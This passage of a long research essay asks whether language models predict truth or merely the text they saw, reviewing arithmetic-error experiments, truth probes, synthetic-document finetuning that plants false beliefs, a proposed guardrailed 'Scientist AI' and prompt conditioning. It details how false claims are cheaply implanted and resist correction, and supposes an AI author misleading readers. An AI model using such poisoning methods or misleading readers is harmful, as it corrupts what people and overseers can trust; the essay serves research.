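If the argument is right, the preference should also grow as the errors become harder to compress, but the preference did not grow. Krestnikov trained models on errors from several wrong rules, with a rule picked at random for each problem. Choosing among N rules adds log₂ N bits per problem. In an early version of the paper, Krestnikov reported that a second wrong rule raised pair accuracy from 47% to 78%, and took this as strong support for the argument. But the share on the correct answer was 47.9% with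 one rule and 47.8% with two, and it fell to 38.7% with ten. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim and now treats compression as one interpretation of the difference between random and coherent errors, not as something the experiments measured.

Another experiment used errors that look varied but that a model can learn to predict. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers, chosen by a simple function of the problem. In the easiest version, the function depended on a single digit. A model that learned the function could predict the exact wrong answer, and would then assign a probability of 50% to that answer and 50% to the correct one.

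Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters partly learned the function. They gave the correct answer 64–72% of the probability shared between it and the wrong answer that the function selected. That figure would have been about 91% if the models had learned nothing about the function. When all possible wrong answers were counted, the correct answer's share fell below 50%. With unpredictable errors, it had stayed above 50% in the models with 418 and 474 million parameters. When the function used two or three digits, the models learned less of it and this share rose back to about 50%.

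This fits the idea that an error carries no extra penalty when it is predictable. But the two kinds of corpora contained different problems, and models trained on predictable errors may have been less confident in the correct answers. A share below 50% is therefore not evidence that they favored false answers.

### Truth or regularity

The best evidence for a world-modeling predictor is that the correct answer's share was 59% when errors were random. The frequencies in the training data don't justify a share above 50%, and exceeding it slightly increases the loss. The measure's known bias only lowers the score. The gap between the correct answer's share and its frequency was larger when errors were more common, reaching 16 points when four out of five solutions were wrong.

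Still, 59% is much closer to the record-modeling predictor's 50% than to the world-modeling predictor's 100%. Imperfect copying could also produce a score of 59%. Suppose a model gives 50% probability to the correct answer, 35% to the listed wrong answers and 15% to wrong answers that the program could never have written. The score ignores the last group, so the correct answer's share is 0.50 ÷ 0.85, or 59%, even though the model gives correct and wrong answers equal weight overall. A model is more likely to make this kind of mistake when the errors are random, because their exact form is hard to learn, than when they follow one coherent rule.

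The coherent errors are the best evidence that models favor regular patterns over truth. Both rules are regular and only one is correct, yet the models gave them about equal probability. When the wrong rule was more common, they usually gave its answer more probability, as a predictor that models records would.

The models may have had no way to tell which rule was correct. Nothing outside the problems supported ordinary algebra over the alternative, so even a predictor that worked by describing the world might not have favored either rule. An earlier version of the paper tested this by adding observations to the text. For example, a solution that used the wrong rule might predict 40 items, followed by a reported count of 50. The observations did not help on ordinary problems without them. Pair accuracy stayed between 48% and 50%, even when each mismatch came with its own improvised excuse.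 Krestnikov suggests that the models learned the mismatch as one more regular pattern. However, these models had only 3.5 million parameters, so the test gives little indication of what a large model would do with better evidence.

Regularity explains these results better than truth does, but the difference may not be visible in everyday use, because people usually take a model's most probable answer. If the wrong answers are scattered, the correct one can be the most probable even for a model that copies the frequencies in its training text. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, the 86-million-parameter models solved 53% of problems after training on random errors and 36% after training on coherent ones. In Friedl and colleagues' theorem about honest answers, an evaluator's errors are likewise harmless unless they change the most probable verdict, as a widely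 shared misconception does.

Krestnikov also replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or consistently, with every "France" becoming "Japan" in the consistent version, for example. Models again showed no preference for the originals over the consistent replacements. With random replacement, pair accuracy was about 70%, but there were too many possible false paragraphs to list. In a simpler test with an average of 2,764 possible wrong versions, even models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct text a share of at most 5.6%. The measure therefore can't yet show whether models favor the truth over random errors in ordinary prose.

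### False statements that occur together

In Krestnikov's main corpora, an error in one solution gives no information about the next. Real text may differ, because a writer who gets one fact wrong may get others wrong too. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that truthful writers share features, as do untruthful ones, and that a model can learn to recognize both groups. They could predict from a model's activations, before it answered, whether its answer would be truthful. Further training on some true facts also made the model more truthful on topics that the training did not cover.

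*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of the idea, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. The data were 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled each event by whether it happened. Of the 71,274 events whose label was certain, 2.09% were "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both false 0.090% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if false events were spread independently. The variance between articles in the share of false events was 23% greater than expected by chance.

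This is weaker evidence than it seems. The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place counts as certain-false. The clusters show that some articles discuss several things that didn't happen, not that articles with one factual mistake tend to contain more.

If false statements cluster, tracking truth lowers a model's loss. The researchers used a toy model to calculate by how much. Each training example contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as two countries with their capitals. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model can therefore use the first pair to tell whether to expect a correct attribute in the second.

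A model that ignores this clue gives the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ every time. It pays log₂(1/ρ) unnecessary bits when the example is true and log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) when it is false. If there are many possible attributes, the average saving from tracking truth is

H(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ)).

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

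The simplest network in the study needs only one layer to do this. It adds the attribute it has memorized for the first subject to an internal vector and subtracts the attribute that follows in the text. If the two attributes match, they largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector. A normalization step then rescales the vector to a standard length, which strengthens what remains, including the prediction for the second subject. If the first subject's attribute is false, less cancels and the prediction stays weaker.

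In a version with more trainable parts and 99% true examples, the network memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 training batches. A linear classifier could not separate true from false examples by the network's activations until about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network began to assign the correct second attribute a lower probability when the first was false.

Large language models behave similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, statements about which languages people speak. The correct answer in a test sentence was 4.55 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. A linear classifier using activations from the model's middle and last layers could also tell true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy. Shifting the activations toward the average for true statements tended to make the correct answer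 more probable, even after false statements.

The model thus has information about which statements are true, and lowers the probability of a correct answer when the preceding text is false. A predictor that models records should do this if false statements occur together. A truth signal inside a model is therefore not evidence that its output will be true. In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject, so a misconception that most writers repeat would count as true.

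The normalization mechanism may also be specific to small networks. The researchers examined copies of Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, saved at different points in its training. They found that the truth signal grew gradually along with memorization, and they saw no sign that normalization produced it.

### What is true and what sounds true

A model may also judge claims by how plausible they sound. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in base models from the Olmo 3 and Apertus families, both of which have published training data. The prompts began with labeled examples that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to label a claim whose plausibility was misleading. For example, a day on Mercury is longer than a year there, though that sounds wrong, and the false claim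 "Frogs are reptiles" sounds right to many people.

The examples fit two rules equally well: labeling claims by whether they are true, or by whether they sound true. Christiano and colleagues' vault example had the same ambiguity, because the training questions did not distinguish a reporter that states the facts from one that states what a person would believe. Here the test claims do distinguish the two rules, since they include 287 surprising truths and 277 claims built around common misconceptions.

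As training continued, the models switched repeatedly between following what was true and what sounded true. Wen and colleagues saw the same instability in other tasks. In one, the answers to a series of arithmetic problems were 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next problem instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

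Ordinary measurement noise doesn't explain the switching. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable, and the switching remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect answers. One more training step barely changed the results, and averaging five saved copies of the model reduced the swings in the counting task without removing them. The researchers suspect that general and superficial solutions to a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data affects which kind the model uses. In a small trial on the counting task, they could push a model toward either kind of solution by choosing what it trained on next.

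These tests can't establish that a model that follows plausibility is a record-modeling predictor. The prompt doesn't say who labeled the examples, and a careful fact-checker and a person relying on intuition would both have labeled the obvious claims correctly, so a predictor of records could reasonably expect either person to label the next one. But the switching shows that a model that fails at one point in training may still have the knowledge it needs, and that a success may not last. A classification based on one saved copy may therefore be wrong for the next, even when their ordinary benchmark scores are nearly identical.

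## Forged documents in training data

A forger writes documents to make a false claim look well supported. Accidental mistakes tend to contradict each other, but forged documents agree, so a model can't find the falsehood by looking for disagreement. A forged document is still good evidence that someone wrote the claim, but how strongly it supports the claim itself depends on how likely the document would be to exist if the claim were false.

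Suppose that ten documents make the same claim. Ten independent writers may have produced them, each of whom would make the claim with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.01 if it is false. Or a single forger may have written all ten, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true. Before seeing the documents, a predictor gives the forger a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the claim a probability p. Ten independent writers would almost never all be wrong, so we can ignore that case. By Bayes' rule,

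P(true | ten documents) = (0.999 × 0.9¹⁰ × p + 0.001 × p) ÷ (0.999 × 0.9¹⁰ × p + 0.001).

| | Plausible claim | Far-fetched claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the documents (p) | 30% | 0.01% |
| World-modeling: the claim is true, given the documents | 99.3% | 3.4% |
| World-modeling: the claim is true, once the forgery is known | 30% | 0.01% |
| Record-modeling: an eleventh document in the collection repeats the claim | 90% | 99.7% |

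A world-modeling predictor should assign a high probability to a plausible claim made in forged documents if nothing indicates that they are forged. If evidence then reveals the forgery, its estimate should return to what it was before the documents, or fall lower if the evidence also shows that the forger was lying. A record-modeling predictor expects the next document to repeat the claim whether or not the forgery is revealed. It is more certain of this when the claim is far-fetched, because such a claim is more likely to come from a forger, who never leaves it out.

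Suppose every forged document opens with a notice that it is a forgery, and someone asks a question about the subject without such a notice. Both predictors should answer as they did before, because the world-modeling predictor has learned nothing that supports the claim, and the record-modeling predictor has learned only that the claim follows such notices.

### Forty thousand documents for one claim

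*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested what language models learn from forgeries. It used synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. AI safety researchers use this method, for example, to plant a hidden quirk in a model so that auditors can practice finding it.

The forgery starts from a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. One universe context, for the false claim that stock traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios, describes a discoverer named Elena Marconi, an Oxford institute that analyzed 14 million trades, and a hedge fund that profits from the effect. A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and generates ideas for specific documents of each type.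 It writes each document and revises it once. Producing 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for a single claim costs roughly $80.

Slocum and colleagues mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to predict the text. They put a short tag before each forged document but did not train the model to predict the tag. Without the web pages and the tag, the model tended to bring up the planted claim when asked about other things. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is an assistant, not a base model, so neither predictor's definition fits it exactly, but this training used the ordinary prediction loss.

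The researchers planted 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility, usually one claim per model.

| Grade | Example of a planted claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports |
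| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For comparison, they also tried to plant the claims with a persuasive system prompt (instructions that come before a conversation) and with AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected model weights.

### How firmly the claims took hold

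In the study, a model counts as believing a claim if it treats the claim like something it learned in ordinary training. The first test, generality, was whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. When the researchers asked for improvements to a trading algorithm, the model trained on documents about Fibonacci ratios built its solution around the ratios and cited Marconi's 2018 research. Models trained on inverse-cube gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the claims appeared just as often in answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

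Synthetic documents and system prompts passed this test for most claims, while AlphaEdit did not. Training on paraphrases of the universe context instead of varied documents worked about as well for direct questions but much less well for indirect ones.

The second test was robustness. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly in models trained on documents, but substantially in models that had only a system prompt. In a four-turn debate, a second language model pointed out contradictions, and the trained models often argued back with details from the universe context. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, kept its planted claims about as often when it reasoned longer, up to 1,200 tokens, and it changed sides in at most 10% of its reasoning traces.

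Forged documents implanted egregiously false claims less firmly. For example, a model that used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems could still identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text.

For the third test, the researchers trained a probe on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements. The probe classed most planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims planted by a system prompt, which models gave up under pressure, so the probe can't show that a belief will last.

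A stricter version planted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers looked for any single direction in the activations that separated false claims from true ones, including claims left out of the probe's training. The search identified most of the planted false claims, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A probe that succeeds may be detecting something other than disbelief. For instance, the synthetic documents use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that their probe relied on this.

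Belief depended on plausibility, and the probability that the original model gave to the false version predicted much of the outcome, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The claims about events after the cutoff are weak evidence, because the original model often rated the false version as more likely before any training. A world-modeling predictor that treated the documents as genuine would show the same dependence on plausibility, as the ten-document example does. But Llama had evidence of forgery, since it rated the forged documents on most subjects as very likely machine-written. The experiments with explicit notices test whether a model uses such evidence when it learns.

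### A notice on every document

In the simplest of these experiments, each forged document opened with a sentence stating that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. A longer notice also summarized the universe context and identified its false parts. When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and identified the documents as false. Training on the documents still made models believe the claims, except that belief in egregious claims fell.

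The researchers then varied the wording and format.

| Addition to the training text | Format | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice that the text is synthetic and false | Documents | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Longer notice that identifies the false parts | Documents | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Notice that the text is "a fake document from Makebelievistan" | Documents | Lower for egregious claims only |
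| Notice in the user's question or the assistant's answer | Chats | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Instruction to pretend that the false claims are true | Documents | None left for egregious claims; for others, much lower on the hardest test |
| Instruction to pretend that the false claims are true | Chats | None left for any grade |

The hardest test shows a model the full true and false accounts side by side and asks which is more likely.

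Slocum and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explains synthetic document finetuning, then used that method to plant a claim in them. These models took up the planted claims as readily as models without the earlier training.

In the chat version of the last experiment, a system prompt gave the universe context, stated that it was false, and told the model to pretend during the conversation that it was true. The researchers removed this prompt for the test, and the model answered as if it had never learned the claims. They think training probably changed whatever the model uses for role-play without changing its ordinary answers.

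A simpler explanation accounts for only part of the result. The system prompt already contained the false claims, so the model could copy them from there, and there was little pressure during training to store them in the weights. But documents with the same preamble still planted some belief. The chat format alone can't explain the result either, because chats with a notice but no instruction to pretend planted the claims about as well as documents did. Preventing belief completely took both the chat format and the instruction.

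These models could tell a forgery from a report but did not use that ability when they learned, and the training loss helps explain why. Suppose a forged cookbook gives 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, another of the planted claims (the correct figure is 350°F). The sentence is the same with or without a notice before it, and the model lowers its loss by giving "450" a higher probability. It can raise that probability everywhere or only in text that follows a notice. Few of the web pages in the mix discuss oven temperatures, so the two solutions have almost the same loss, and training does not favor the narrower one.

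The models behaved like neither an event-modeling predictor nor a record-modeling one. They learned a claim from text where it was predictable and repeated it in text where they had no evidence for it. A record-modeling predictor would have learned that 450°F follows a notice and would still have answered 350°F to a plain question.

The models in these tests are now more than a year old. Within each model family, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the planted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 readily learned them from synthetic chats. Slocum and colleagues note that future training might teach models to question what they have learned, so their results may not hold for current models.

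### Learning which sources to trust

Earlier experiments got models to learn more from one source than from another. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, in two stages. They replaced most of the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases. The training text contained questions and answers about the aliases, along with "definitions" linking an alias to a person.

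Each definition began with one of two tags. One tag marked reliable definitions, which always matched the answers elsewhere in the training text. For example, if a reliable definition linked the alias xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The other tag marked unreliable definitions, which never matched the answers. An unreliable definition might link abc to Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. Both tags were random six-character strings, so the model could learn the difference only from the training text.

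The second stage trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. The researchers then asked about these aliases, and the model's answers agreed with the definitions more often for those with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training in the first stage had changed how much the model learned from each kind of definition in the second.

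They describe the differences across 20 training runs as small but significant. The gap was relatively larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It also depended on how well the tag predicted reliability. If definitions with either tag matched the answers half the time, the tag made no difference. If the tag was right 95% of the time, it influenced the model more than whether a particular definition had matched the answers.

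The model probably doesn't recall the source when it answers. Researchers could not identify which tag had introduced an alias by probing the model's activations, so the difference more likely arises during learning. One possible mechanism involves gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights. The gradient from a definition was more similar to the gradients from questions about the same alias when the definition had the reliable tag. Learning such a definition would then also improve the answers.

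The effect mostly disappeared unless the person's name came last in the definition. Training on very large batches also removed it, though this made the model worse at everything else too. When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, which fits poorly with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable source. When they combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag did best again.

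All of this work used artificial data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a related finding by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), whose models answered questions about useful documents better when a fixed string preceded those documents. In that study, "useful" meant that the subject came up often, not that the source was right.

A later test on more realistic text found little sign of learned trust. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims in their forged documents to well-known people and institutions in one version, attributed them to believable invented ones in another, and removed every affiliation in a third. Belief was the same in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

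The two studies may be compatible. In the first, the tag perfectly predicted whether a definition would agree with other training text, so using it lowered the loss. The name of a famous university predicts this much less reliably, and a notice of forgery is probably too rare in ordinary training text for a model to have learned what should follow from it. A direct test would be to train a model on many forgeries with notices, along with documents that contradict them, and then add a new claim under the same notice.

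### Marking claims and facts before training

Bengio and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organization LawZero, propose a design called the Scientist AI. They mark this distinction in the training data in advance, as in the Flat Earth example, so that the model doesn't have to discover it. By default, they treat each item as a communication act rather than a factual observation, even if the text is neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes the statement that a certain person said "Hello!", and "Red is the best color" becomes a statement about what someone said or prefers.

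Recording who said something works well for a lie, since the liar did make the claim. A forgery is harder because its stated source may also be false. If the system recorded that an Oxford institute had reported on 14 million trades, the record would be wrong, because the institute never did. A safe record would include only the text and the address where a crawler found it, and would leave the authorship uncertain. Bengio and colleagues expect the marking to give partial protection against planted data, but they don't rule out attacks that affect much of the training data or the marking system itself.

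Measurements raise a similar problem. The design assumes that every item recorded as an observation is true, but a broken temperature logger records 0.0 in July, and the camera behind the robber's screen shows a diamond. These readings would enter the data as facts if they were marked as direct measurements of the air or the room. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the marking may introduce rare errors, and they propose data-quality checks and more cautious predictions. To handle tampering, the system would have to record each reading only as what the instrument reported.

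### One model, two questions

The notices in the forgery experiments were also a kind of marking, and they mostly failed. The Scientist AI would differ in what it trains the model to do. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the words of a document. This design would instead train a predictor, Q, to estimate the probability that a statement y is true given a context x and the whole marked dataset D:

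Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D).

The training loss must be zero when Q equals this probability for every question, and positive otherwise. The right-hand side depends only on the dataset and the prior, which is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The prior should favor simple explanations.

The truth of most claims never appears in the data, so it must be modeled as a latent variable. A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that might account for a record, and Q assigns them probabilities. If the record is that an author wrote X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. Training then adjusts Q's probability for X according to how well X helps to explain the records, including other people's claims about X and any relevant measurements. The Explainer may also propose that one forger wrote everything. The ten-document example shows how to weigh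 that explanation against the truth of X.

Users could then ask the same model for either prediction. The model should assign a low probability to "Cakes bake best at 450°F", which is a claim about the world, but might assign a high one to "A 2025 baking manual states that cakes bake best at 450°F", which is a claim about a record. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with claims of the second kind, the model can still do everything an ordinary language model can. To predict the next word of a text, a user could ask for the probability that the text has any continuation beginning with that word. They have not tested this.

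### The safety argument

The Scientist AI is meant to predict what people and machines will do without acquiring goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues think that models pick up goals partly by imitating human writing and partly from training that rewards the effects of their answers. In the Scientist AI, a threat or a plan in the training data is a fact about its writer that Q has to explain. Training also uses a fixed dataset and never favors one version of Q over another because of the effects its answers had or would have.

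A *guardrail* then checks each answer before release. It uses Q to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it doesn't. It compares the two using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If releasing the answer raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The system withholds the answer if the rise reaches a set threshold.

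Q could therefore cause a large harm only by underestimating the danger again and again in a coordinated way. The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Q that would do this:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping randomly initialized predictors by their loss and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The researchers concede that neither can be calculated directly in practice, but they expect C to be small because training contains no signal favoring dangerous predictors.

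Their example for R is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical turns each, Q would have to make 10,000 errors in the dangerous direction. If each error independently had a 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small because the illustration does assume it. If a single misjudgment, such as treating a certain kind of flattery as harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the chance would be about 1%. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors might be much more common if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors easily vary.

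Forged data could also cause a shared error, and the theorem does not protect against this. In the theorem, danger depends on the ideal probabilities that follow from the dataset, not on what is true. If forgeries make those probabilities wrong, a perfectly trained Q will be wrong too. The argument therefore assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the result.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

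One objection is that the marking forces its designers to settle disputed questions. The reply is that they can leave these questions open, because people who disagree about whether torture is wrong can still agree that a certain person said it is. Disputed claims go into the data as communication acts, and Q estimates whether they are true if they have a truth value. Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that Q would reach the right answer about moral claims.

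This answers the objection for disputed claims but not for those marked as facts, which Q must treat as true. The paper is not entirely consistent about which claims count as facts. It lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but it also states that scientific theories that people communicate are communication acts, so Q can compare them with rival theories. Designers may mark some scientific statements as facts, so someone still has to decide which ones, although a cautious designer could limit the effect of that choice by marking very little as fact.

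A more serious objection concerns questions that no one has verified. Outside mathematics and the sciences, almost all the data would be communication acts, so Q would have few directly observed facts to learn from. Requiring "X is true" among the explanations ensures that Q is trained to assign probabilities to facts in every field, but the variable could come to stand for "well-informed people would assert X" instead. It would still explain what people write, much as Christiano and colleagues' human simulator gives the right answer whenever people can check it.

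Bengio and colleagues argue that the intended meaning should explain the data more simply than such a misreading, because the same variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, as well as claims by people with different interests. That is plausible where measurements and opinions differ often enough. Elsewhere, Krestnikov's experiments are a reason for caution, because the models tested gave a coherent false rule as much probability as the true one when nothing outside the problems favored either.

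The paper presents this kind of generalization as an assumption to test and describes the design as only a partial solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. One proposed test compares Q's answers to the factual and attributed forms of the same claim. Another uses fields where the training data contain mostly claims and few observations. With measurements from such a field held out of training, testers could check whether Q's factual answers match the measurements or the prevailing opinion.

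The design also calls for training Q from scratch. A first experiment could use less compute by finetuning an existing model with the new objective and marked data. Bengio and colleagues accept that this could provide evidence about the approach. The forged documents would make a good test set because ordinary finetuning with a notice on every document has already failed on them.

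## Prompts that describe something that did not happen

Forged documents change what a model learns in training, but a prompt can make a false claim to a model that has finished training. Its writer often wants to know what would follow if the claim were true. Hubinger and colleagues point out that prompting a language model instead means conditioning on a piece of text existing, which they call an *observation conditional*. In the vault example, that would mean supposing that the camera shows a diamond, while an *event conditional* would mean supposing that the diamond is there, whatever the camera shows.

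A third operation, an *intervention*, supposes that someone makes the event happen and leaves everything before it unchanged. For example, say Reyes lost an election for governor to Holt, and the model's training data covers the result thoroughly.

| Operation | What the predictor supposes | Likeliest explanation | Polls before the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation conditional | A news story reports that Reyes won | Someone invented the story | Probably right that Holt was ahead |
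| Event conditional | Reyes won | The reports of Holt's victory are wrong, perhaps because of a miscount | May have underestimated Reyes |
| Intervention | Someone changes the result to a Reyes victory | The change itself | Exactly as they were |

The first two operations differ in what the predictor should infer about the past. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, which strongly implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. Burying treasure there tomorrow would imply nothing about whether any was there yesterday. People who ask "what if Reyes had won?" usually want the intervention, because they are curious about her time in office, not a miscount.

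The inferred explanation also depends on what information the model has. In another of their examples, a model is given the observation that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it might infer that he went home to his family. If its information includes the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there was an earthquake.

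### The election story in numbers

Suppose the model gives a probability of one in a million to Reyes really having won, and one in ten thousand to someone having written alternate history with that premise. Suppose also that a genuine report and the fiction would open in the same way. Given that opening, the probability of fiction is

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.000001) = 0.99.

The prompt raises the probability that Reyes won from one in a million to about one in a hundred, but Holt is still almost certainly the governor. A world-modeling predictor would therefore depart from the story and name Holt as the winner. A record-modeling predictor would continue the story, as alternate history 99% of the time and as a genuine report 1% of the time. The two continuations might look alike for several paragraphs, because good alternate history imitates the news.

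Neither predictor's output shows what would have happened if the event in the prompt had occurred. The fiction comes closer, but its author chooses events that make a good story, and an accurate prediction of the fiction would include those choices.

Real models may not estimate such small probabilities well. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models give improbable sentences a higher probability than impossible ones. In one comparison, every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. The study suggests that the models may rely on how typical a sentence is and how closely its words relate to the context.

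### When corroboration helps

Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations to get a model to treat a prompt as a description of reality. For a textbook that claims to solve a hard problem, these could include sightings of the book on several days, technical reviews, reports from reliable news outlets and cryptographically signed endorsements. The researchers expect this to work in the long run and compare it to getting more cameras.

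How much another document helps depends on how much more likely it would be to exist if the event were real. Suppose a real victory for Reyes would always produce further articles, and a typical alternate history includes each further article with probability 1 in 10. The middle column below assumes that all alternate histories are typical. The last column assumes that one in ten is elaborate and always includes every article.

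| Further articles in the prompt | Probability of fiction, no elaborate fiction | Probability of fiction, some elaborate fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 90.9% |

If some fiction is elaborate, the probability of fiction never falls below 90.9%, however many articles the prompt contains. The first few articles rule out careless writers, but a careful writer of fiction would have supplied the later ones too. Only evidence that writers of fiction rarely produce could lower the probability further. A valid signature from the election authority is one example, but nobody can get one for a result that never happened.

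Labels on the training data, such as each document's true web address, might help. A prompt could then include the address of a trusted newspaper. Hubinger and colleagues note that such a label is still only an observation, which someone could have faked or got wrong. They suggest that developers commit to training only on genuine labels, so that the model has no basis for predicting false ones.

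If an observation is unlikely enough, the model may treat it as part of a prompt that someone wrote to extract a prediction, rather than as a true report or fiction. It might then predict how a person would extend the prompt. Similarly, a video with subtle violations of physics might lead it to predict an animated film.

Developers could also remove everything that contradicts the premise from the training data. A model trained without any mention of Holt's victory would have little basis for treating a story about Reyes's victory as false. This comes closer to an event conditional, as long as the model doesn't learn to predict the filtering instead.

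### A paper that claims to solve alignment

Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated the problem in January 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and had it always choose the most probable next token. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. The model wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution, then gave general advice about defining a system's goals. This is a good prediction of the record, since a paper with that title would probably not have contained a solution.

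They then put "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) in front of the title. This time the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and outlined its contents. Both outputs were the model's first attempts.

The second output looks more like a real attempt at the problem, but Hubinger and colleagues could not tell whether it was the model's best one. The longer title makes it more likely that the document *claims* to contain a solution. A model would write such a claim whether it was doing its best to solve the problem or imitating the style of a research group. Nobody had a correct solution to compare the text with.

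The model had also been trained with human feedback, which made the result harder to interpret. The base version wasn't a good substitute because, with the same settings, it tended to repeat itself or recite memorized text.

A title promising the proof of a theorem would make a better test, because a proof checker could determine whether the proof was correct. A correct proof would show that the model could prove the theorem, but an incorrect one could mean either that the model had failed or that it had imitated an author who failed.

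Asking for better work can also change which author the model predicts. Hubinger and colleagues observe that an exceptionally strong chess game would most likely have come from excellent human players in 1990, but almost certainly from an AI by 2022. If a prompt describes research that people are unlikely to produce, a good predictor may attribute it to an AI too. That AI might try to mislead its readers, in which case an accurate prediction of its paper would also be misleading.

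### Training models to accept a premise

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as true. They wanted an alternative to synthetic document finetuning, which needs a new training run for each set of claims. Prompting alone needs no training, but Slocum and colleagues had found that models abandon the resulting beliefs under pressure.

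Their first method combines the two. An AI model wrote about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas. For each fact used in training, other models produced up to 500 documents written as if it were true. Each training example began with the fact inside a "facts" tag in the system prompt, followed by one of these documents. The researchers trained the model to predict the document but not the tag. For testing, they put a new false fact in the tag and used the model as an ordinary assistant.

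Training on the documents alone made the model assert false facts even when the tag was absent, in 56% of cases at one training setting. The researchers therefore added documents about true facts, along with ordinary requests whose tag was missing, empty or irrelevant. The model learned to answer these requests as it had before training. The added examples rewarded it for asserting each false fact only when the prompt had the tag, unlike the training on forged documents with notices.

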